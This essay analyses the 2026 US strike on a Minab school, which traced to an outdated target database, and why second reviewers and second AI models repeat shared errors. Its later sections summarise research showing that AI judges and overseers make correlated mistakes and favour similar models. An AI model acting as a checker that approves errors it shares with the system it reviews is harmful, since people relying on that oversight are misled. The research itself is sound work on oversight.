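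The military says it assesses the aftermath of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. If a review counted the bystanders but accepted the target's label, it would record a misidentified man as a dead militant. This would make the list look more accurate than it was.

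## The Minab school strike: an outdated target database

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American target database still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The entry had been correct but became a false positive when Iran turned the building into a school, and later decisions that relied on it repeated the mistake.

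A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike, and munitions experts thought the missile fragments were consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. About four months later he still said "I don't think it was us", according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The Pentagon had not published its full report by mid-October, so most of the known details come from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

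### From naval base to school

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building and the naval base on one site |
| By 2016 | A fence separates the two, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the change and records it in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Later | Reviews of the building leave the database entry as it was |
| December 2025 | A satellite image shows people playing in the school yard |
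| Shortly before the war | Databases warn that information on Iranian targets needs updating, and senior commanders go ahead without it |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school |

The satellite dates come from a CNN report of 7 July, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). The analyst's note and the later reviews appear in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report.

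Iran carried out the conversion openly. Just Security reports that workers took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had a colourful website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The Associated Press found that boys and girls studied there in separate rooms, though many accounts call it a girls' school. It belonged to a network of more than 30 schools for families with close ties to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base next door, and others came from local families with no such connection.

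An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that this finding was not shared widely enough between agencies. The people who prepared the targets did not know about it.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, its age can't fully explain the error, because an image from 2019 should have shown a fence and entrances that were there by 2016. Someone either did not look at the image closely or did not compare it with an older one. A building that keeps the same roof looks much the same from above for years, so a reviewer who checked only that it still stood at the listed coordinates would have approved the entry every time.

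### MIDB, MARS and the list of places not to hit

The official American target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. A more automated successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and that some target data were 10 or 20 years old during the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s. The military therefore had at least a decade's warning that its entries could be out of date.

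In a database of this kind, an entry stays as it is until a person changes it. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 used a different digital tool, so someone would have had to copy the finding across by hand. At least two intelligence databases have never had a connection to the official one. (British border staff had a similar problem with Helios, where they could see that a record was wrong but couldn't amend it.)

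The way the database divides up a site may have made things worse. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the blogger dolos guesses that the whole naval compound had a single entry, with several aiming points on individual buildings, and that planners copied these into a contingency plan for war with Iran that went unused for years. If that guess is right, it would explain why nobody created a new record for the new school. An analyst would have had to notice that one corner of an existing target no longer belonged to it. The base was still there and still a lawful target, so a reviewer who checked the entry as a whole would have found it mostly right.

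The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected places. Such a list could have exposed the mistake, since it records a building's use whether or not anyone wants to attack it, but these lists were also out of date. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that this was common knowledge there. The centre had been updating the lists until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically cut its staff. According to ProPublica, Bryant had been a senior adviser in the department's programme for reducing civilian harm, so he is well informed but has a stake in the programme's reputation.

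A DIA spokesperson did not directly address the flaws in the databases or the delay to MARS, but cited the thoroughness of the agency's analysts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism for two decades. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

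### Warnings before the war

Three people told CNN that the MIDB and MARS databases both contained warnings that the data on Iranian targets needed updating before use, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. The warnings appeared in the platform staff used to develop the targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the three said the commanders approved the strikes for "expediency", according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

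According to Xinhua's summary, Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets during the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts did not have time to update everything, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces. When the war started, many lower-priority entries, including the Minab site, were still based on old information, some of it about ten years old.

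That order of work makes sense because aircraft and launchers move, so information about them goes stale in hours, whereas a naval base rarely moves. Commanders' decision to strike unchecked targets on the first day, along with the ones their analysts had updated, is much harder to defend. If a target was too unimportant to re-check before the war, the military would presumably have lost little by waiting a few days to attack it.

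The warnings may also have been easy to ignore because they covered so many entries. An officer can use an alert that appears on one target in a hundred to decide where to look, but when alerts appear on most of the list, the officer must either stop the whole operation or get used to dismissing them. Alerts that widespread also don't help the officer notice that one particular building has become a school.

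### The strike and the dead

American and Israeli bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift home, but they told him their father was on his way. He left with his son for the supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

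Accounts differ on how many missiles struck the school. Just Security reports that three hit the compound in succession and that the second killed pupils whom the principal had moved to a prayer room. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports two missiles. The Associated Press could not establish the number, though its analysis of satellite images shows damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

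Nobody has published a complete official list of the dead. The counts below come from the Associated Press, Cohen, ProPublica, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

| Who counted | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian health officials | More than 165 | ProPublica |
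| Iranian state media | 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian authorities | At least 175 | Human Rights Watch |
| No source given | About 180 | Bloomberg Government |
| Iranian state media | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) | Cohen |

Airwars' count is probably the most reliable, because the group spent months matching names and identities. It identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 staff members and five parents. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that 168 children and 14 adults died. Someone may have mistaken a total death toll of 168 for the number of children, since Iranian officials and the national football team used "168" as a symbol of the attack. Airwars also counted between 95 and 111 injured.

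### How the entry passed every review

The naval base was a deliberate target, meaning that planners selected it in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the military normally approves such targets. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets that it has built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and a commander approves the attack.

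A lawyer mainly checks whether a target is lawful as the file describes it, and a target listed as a naval base is. Just Security observes that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the error. The commander was in the same position, with the added reassurance that a lawyer had approved the target. All of them could have done their own part carefully and still approved the school as a target, because they relied on the same record. A second reviewer of a shared record is much less useful than it would be if the reviewers' errors were independent.

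Reviewers in the final two days had better tools. If they noticed an anomaly, they could request software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. It is unclear whether anyone did. But reviewers needed a reason for suspicion before requesting the comparison, which was itself the most likely way to find one. Albergotti notes that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

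American procedures also include target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder, this step is optional. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but it is not clear whether CENTCOM carried it out. Just Security describes a stricter doctrine, which tells targeting officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited label. The two descriptions may both be right, because doctrine can require officers to be sure of a target and still let the commander decide whether to order vetting.

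Maven was unlikely to catch the error unless someone had built it to check for errors. The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons, which reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Just Security argues that if Maven loaded the DIA's labels without checking them, it may have given an existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who assumed that such an advanced system would flag stale data would also have had less reason to check the entry's date.

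The evidence that could have corrected the error was outside all these systems. The school appeared on public maps and in Iranian business listings, and an ordinary internet search would have found it.

### The dispute over AI's role

In the first weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside Maven, and The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

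In March 2026, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the human analysts who had built the target list for missing the changes at the site. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who reviewed the list.

Six months later, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. According to Erfan's account of that report, officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI as contributing causes. A Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), names Maven as the system involved. Some of the coverage overstated AI's role. Erfan's headline has the Pentagon blaming AI for the strike, although his text gives AI as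 one cause among several. PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster with no reason to be lenient toward the Pentagon, emphasized the whole chain of failures in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026).

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources mostly explained how the false entry got onto the list, a mistake people made years before Maven could have played any part. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it in 2026, when the military had fewer people to check targets and relied on software for work that had once taken analysts hours. Bloomberg's sources probably knew more, since they had taken part in the review, but outsiders cannot judge how much weight the report gives to AI until the Pentagon publishes it.

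An AI system could have found the school, but the most advanced one the military had did not. Software could search the internet for every target and report conflicts, and The Decoder mentions a proposal for an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military's systems serve "primarily to maximize operational efficiency" by generating as many high-value targets as possible. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

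Maven may therefore have contributed most by speeding up the strikes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With slower planning tools, CENTCOM might not have reached a low-priority naval base until days later, after the schools had closed. The database entry would still have been wrong, but far fewer children would have been in the building.

### The duty to verify targets

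The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, and schools count as civilian unless an armed force is using them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. As Human Rights Watch notes, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but these rules are widely regarded as customary law, which binds all states.

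Attackers cannot meet this duty by relying on a database label alone. The protocol defines a military objective by what it contributes to military action "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building's use in 2013 does not settle its status in 2026. If there is doubt about a place such as a school, attackers must presume it is civilian.

How much checking is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Officers under fire may have to act on an old map, but the Minab target was a fixed site on a list that planners had kept for years, and the evidence that it was a school was public. A five-minute internet search for each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, roughly a week's work for two people. It would miss many things, but it would probably have found a school with its own website. Just Security concludes that the strike is hard to reconcile with the "everything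 feasible" standard, and treats the failure to verify as a separate violation from the attack on a civilian object.

The American position is more lenient towards the decision-makers. It accepts an attack as lawful if they reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. The dispute is then about whether the belief was reasonable, and the warnings that CNN reported make it harder to argue that it was. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to go ahead with such old intelligence "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams.

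Even so, a war crimes prosecution looks unlikely. The crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent, and nobody in the chain of command seems to have known that the building was a school. Just Security thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The warnings they received were only about the age of the data, and the 2019 note about this building never reached them.

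Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge because it requires only negligence. A prosecutor would still need to show that a particular person had a duty to update or check this entry and failed. That is difficult if, as an American official told CNN, the failures stretched over years and several agencies. Everyone relied on somebody else's record, which let the error survive and also makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible.

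### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a similar mistake 27 years earlier. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told a congressional committee that July about a longer chain of errors than the outdated map that accounts of the bombing often blame.

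An intelligence officer had the street address of the procurement agency but not its exact location. He estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, which is adequate for navigating on the ground but far too imprecise for aiming bombs, and he identified the wrong building. The reviewers then checked databases that should have shown any protected sites nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the military or intelligence databases they used had its new location, and several still listed its old address in another part of the city.

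If four independent databases had each had a 20% chance of missing the embassy's move, the chance that all four would miss it would have been about one in 600. But nobody had entered the new address in any of the databases, so checking more of them added almost nothing. American diplomats had visited the new embassy several times, so people in the government knew where it was. One officer doubted the target's location and raised his concerns, but they did not stop the attack.

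In Belgrade, the target's position was wrong from the start, and the outdated embassy records only prevented anyone from noticing. The Minab target had once been correct, but its record became outdated. In both cases, a US government employee had the correct information, but no procedure moved it into the database that others would consult. Tenet also told the committee that database maintenance had suffered as the agencies' workforce was spread thin, and Shanahan said something similar about targeting staff after Minab.

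### How many other entries were wrong

The known deaths at Minab come from one wrong entry, but according to CNN's sources, nobody had updated the information on many lower-priority targets in Iran by the time the war began. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets had changed use, or how many of them American forces attacked.

Old entries can still be correct, and most naval bases from 2013 are probably still naval bases. But the same error recurs across an ageing target list, because every site that has stopped being military stays listed as a target until someone removes it. The list will also omit new military sites, which is a problem for the attacker but does not endanger civilians.

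News reports are a poor guide to the number of such errors. Minab attracted attention because so many children died in one place. A missile that destroyed an empty warehouse, which the army had sold to a grocer years before, would probably never make the news. To estimate the error rate, CENTCOM could have compared a random sample of the old entries with recent images. If 1% of them had been wrong, a sample of 300 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the lesson was to review target lists periodically and more closely. (An expiry date on each entry would force such a review.)

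The military had reason to re-check the remaining old entries soon after the strike, because officials "knew within days how the mistake happened", according to one of CNN's sources. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and American and Israeli forces together had hit 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor. It is not publicly known whether anyone re-checked the entries during that time.

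The investigators' findings do not seem to have reached many people. After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. It completed the first two within a week, and they indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, DIA analysts usually review all the available intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because such a serious case needed people from outside the agencies involved.

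The investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. By comparison, after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what went wrong in less than a month.

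## Why second reviewers and second models often repeat the error

Agencies that worry about wrong flags usually add a second opinion from another official, program or AI model. The American military had several people review its targets before the Minab strike, but they all worked from the same record. Software engineers measured a similar problem in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

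In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs fail independently.

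Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

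Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 17 of the others were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom can't explain them. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics rather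 than to the specification.

Voting would still have helped a lot. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The published counts imply that in a random group of three, at least two would have failed together on about 37. That is 19 times fewer failures than with one program, but more than 30 times as many as there would be if the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and did not show that the method never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had involved.

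### Why independent reviewers fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If you pick a programmer and an input at random, the chance of failure is the average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ]. Now pick two programmers independently. On a given input x, the chance that both their programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x), so over all inputs it is the average of θ². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

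P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two separate failure rates, which is how often both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, programs fail together more often than the product of their rates.

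Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and 10% of programs fail on each of these, while no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 1%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. They would actually fail together on 0.1%, ten times as many.

In a benefits system, a family that flew home to Belfast through Dublin is a hard case for anyone who has only British flight records. If two analysts wrote matching rules independently, both rules would probably flag that family.

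Adding reviewers can make errors more likely in the hardest cases. If 60% of reviewers would get a case wrong, a majority vote of three reviewers is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 73%.

The derivation assumes that both programmers come from the same population. If the second reviewer works differently and finds different cases hard, the covariance between a case's difficulty for one reviewer and its difficulty for the other replaces the variance. The covariance is zero if the cases that are hard for one reviewer are no harder than average for the other. It is negative if each reviewer does well where the other does badly, and they then fail together less often than independence predicts.

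### The beta-factor

Reliability engineers rarely know how hard each situation will be for their equipment, so they often use a simpler measure called the beta-factor. It is the share of a component's failures that are due to a common cause, one that disables all the similar components at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

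If two pumps each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed, and a beta-factor of 10% (the share of each pump's failures that come from a shared cause), the chance that a common cause such as a flood disables both is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The chance that both fail for separate reasons is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. Both pumps therefore fail together about once in every 10,000 times they are needed, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third pump hardly helps, because the same flood would disable it too.

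A wrong entry in the population register can mislead both officials who review a welfare case, much as a flood can disable both a pump and its backup. Engineers can estimate the beta-factor, the share of failures that come from a shared cause, by studying records of pumps that visibly failed. A welfare agency would find this hard because a wrong flag that two officials both approved looks just like a correct one.

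### Rejected by every system

If an employer wrongly rejects someone, a second employer may correct the mistake by hiring them. This is less likely under algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. If both use the same ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the list, with all the errors the list contains. If it made its own ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates afresh.

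Both firms can end up worse off with the shared algorithm, even though using it is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. The model is very simple, and its result does not mean that every shared algorithm does harm.

Bommasani studies outcome homogenisation, which occurs when the same applicants get a bad result from every system. The paper measures it by dividing the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if their failures were independent. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000. If the real share is one in 50, the measure is 20.

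In one experiment, the researchers trained sets of models for different tasks on US census data, using the same people's records for some sets and separate samples for others. Sharing records generally increased homogenisation, but comparing the models' accuracy would not have revealed this, because accuracy was almost the same either way. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In the image tests, it made outcomes less homogeneous than training each model from scratch, possibly because the shared model had been trained on much broader data.

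Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. Toups and Bommasani found that homogeneous outcomes in deployed systems mostly persisted as the models improved.

Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated a job market using real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a range of language models, around 20% got none.

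Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so the 20% is not an error rate. Monoculture also had an advantage in the simulation. When all firms used the same model and each had one vacancy, the applicants who found work tended to get jobs they liked better, because the favourites had several offers to choose from.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues also measured shared errors directly, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came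 from different companies.

The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the reason two models choose the same wrong answer makes little practical difference, because if one is checking the other, it will approve the mistake regardless.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, on a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

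Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

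In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Using the formula for the information in correlated cases, N/[1 + (N − 1)r], the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

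"Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, and people often disagree about such sentences. Legal questions have clearer answers, but the pattern was similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in both papers.

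| Task | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

At least one of the 15 models knew the right answer to 98.4% of the legal questions, but the others often outvoted it. (In practice, an agency would not know in advance which single model was best, so the last column is a demanding standard.)

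An average correlation can also obscure how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. However, the 5.2% comes from just 17 problems, and every model may have appeared to fail some of them because of a wrong answer key or a marking fault.

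Choosing models from different companies helps less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading their judgements from their internal activity as well as their written answers. With one method of reading internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the two models in a cross-family pair still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, cross-family pairs did slightly worse. A less similar model may also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit.

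A second AI system may repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different kind of system. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", another type of automated judge.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described in 1999, people who had a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events when the aid failed to flag them. They also followed its wrong recommendations when their instruments showed something else. People without the aid monitored the instruments better.

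Other experiments have not found this bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more wary of discrimination.

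People can also trust algorithms too little. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had been more accurate.

The Dutch result is consistent with officials deferring to algorithms as much as they defer to human experts, so it doesn't show that they check algorithms carefully. It suggests that some of the problem is deference to advice in general. If so, a second human reviewer who sees the first one's decision may also go along with it.

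Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies justify using faulty algorithms. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

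Working conditions matter too. "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule," Green said, as quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*. An official with hundreds of cases to clear and no reward for finding errors has good reason to accept the machine's answer, regardless of how much they trust machines.

Green's critique is persuasive about policies that only require a person to be present, but it doesn't follow that removing the person would be better. In Michigan, fraud findings were reversed much less often when staff had taken part in them, which suggests that staff caught some errors.

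### Reviewers who cannot see the error

A reviewer who never defers to the machine can still miss its errors if they see only the data it used. Staff at HM Revenue & Customs could not have learned from the travel record that a family had driven home across the Irish border, however sceptical they were.

Reviewers' deference to the system and missing information need different remedies. Agencies can reduce deference by giving reviewers more time, training them, or hiding the system's recommendation until they have formed their own view, but these steps don't add missing facts to the file. Even if officers in Gaza had spent an hour on the same phone records, instead of the extremely brief checks they reported, they might not have learned that a militant had given his phone to his brother.

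An agency could find out which problem it has by testing reviewers on cases whose true status it has already established. Half would get the file with the system's recommendation, and half would get the same file without it. If the second group caught many more errors, deference was a large part of the problem. If both groups missed the same errors, the file probably lacked the evidence needed to find them.

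Models that check each other's answers face the same limit. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. It asks a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that consistently gets the answer backwards passes the test, just as an official's file can be consistent and still wrong.

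### When a second opinion is worth having

Second opinions remove independent errors, which are common in most systems. For example, one tired official may misread a date that another would read correctly. Agreement is informative even when errors are correlated. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were right 91% of the time when they were unanimous, while majority votes over all the items were right 72% of the time. However, 91% is far below the near-certainty that nine independent judges would provide if they all agreed.

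Carefully chosen panels can do better. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that panels of three or four models from different families were better at picking out correct answers than models trained to score reasoning. A split vote was also a useful sign that a question needed more work. But the paper acknowledges that voting can't help when all the models share a misconception. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models that seemed to produce their answers in different ways. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random, so most of the errors remained.

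A reviewer who uses different evidence can catch more of a system's errors than a second model trained on the same records, even if the reviewer is less accurate overall, because the reviewer's mistakes mostly fall on different people. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. A second model trained on the same records also wrongly flags 1%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Both will wrongly flag about 0.5% of innocent people (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0099), so the second model repeats about half of the first one's mistakes. Suppose instead that a clerk checks a separate set of records and wrongly confirms 20% of innocent people, independently of the system's errors. The system and the clerk will then both wrongly flag only 0.2% of innocent people.

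*JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels of AI judges that check facts from memory. When the judges agree that a claim is true but the risk of a shared error looks high, the method checks the claim against outside evidence instead of adding another vote.

But a different source will also have cases it cannot settle. The payroll check on child benefit claimants, for example, could not clear those who had no job. An unemployed mother who flew home through Dublin would wrongly appear in both sources to have left the country, and HMRC would have to ask her or someone who knew the family.

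## Safeguards that detect or limit shared errors

Comparing decisions with outside evidence can reveal shared errors that a second review of the same records would usually repeat. Other safeguards limit how many people an error can affect before someone notices it.

### Random audits

A random audit checks randomly chosen cases against outside evidence, so it can expose almost any shared cause of error, including a loosely defined label, an outdated register or a faulty formula. It fails if the auditors rely on the system's own records or definitions, which may have happened in the Gaza sample check.

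A sample of 300 flagged cases gives a good estimate of the overall error rate but is a poor way to find clusters of related errors. If a faulty data feed accounts for 1% of all flags, the sample will contain only three of its cases on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 10% of the other flags are wrong for unrelated reasons, the sample will contain about 33 errors, and auditors are unlikely to notice that three came from the same feed.

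If a faulty data feed supplies 1% of cases, auditors would need a random sample of 3,000 to expect 30 from that feed. Drawing a separate sample from each data source takes far less work. If every flag from the feed is wrong, ten cases from it are enough to reveal the problem, because at the usual 10% error rate the chance of ten errors in a row is one in ten billion. But it is hard to know which breakdown to use. Auditors usually compare groups of people, such as nationalities, but a shared error may instead be concentrated in entries from one data source, matches made by one version of the matching rule, or entries of a certain age.

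About 800 of Britain's 23,794 child benefit suspensions were in Northern Ireland, where around 90% were wrong, against 59% overall. A random sample of 300 would have included about ten Northern Irish families, nine of them wrongly suspended. At the national rate, nine or more errors in ten cases would occur about 4% of the time, so an auditor comparing a dozen regions could easily put the result down to chance. A sample of 100 Northern Irish cases would have left no doubt. (Anyone who oversamples a region has to weight it back to its true share before calculating the national rate.)

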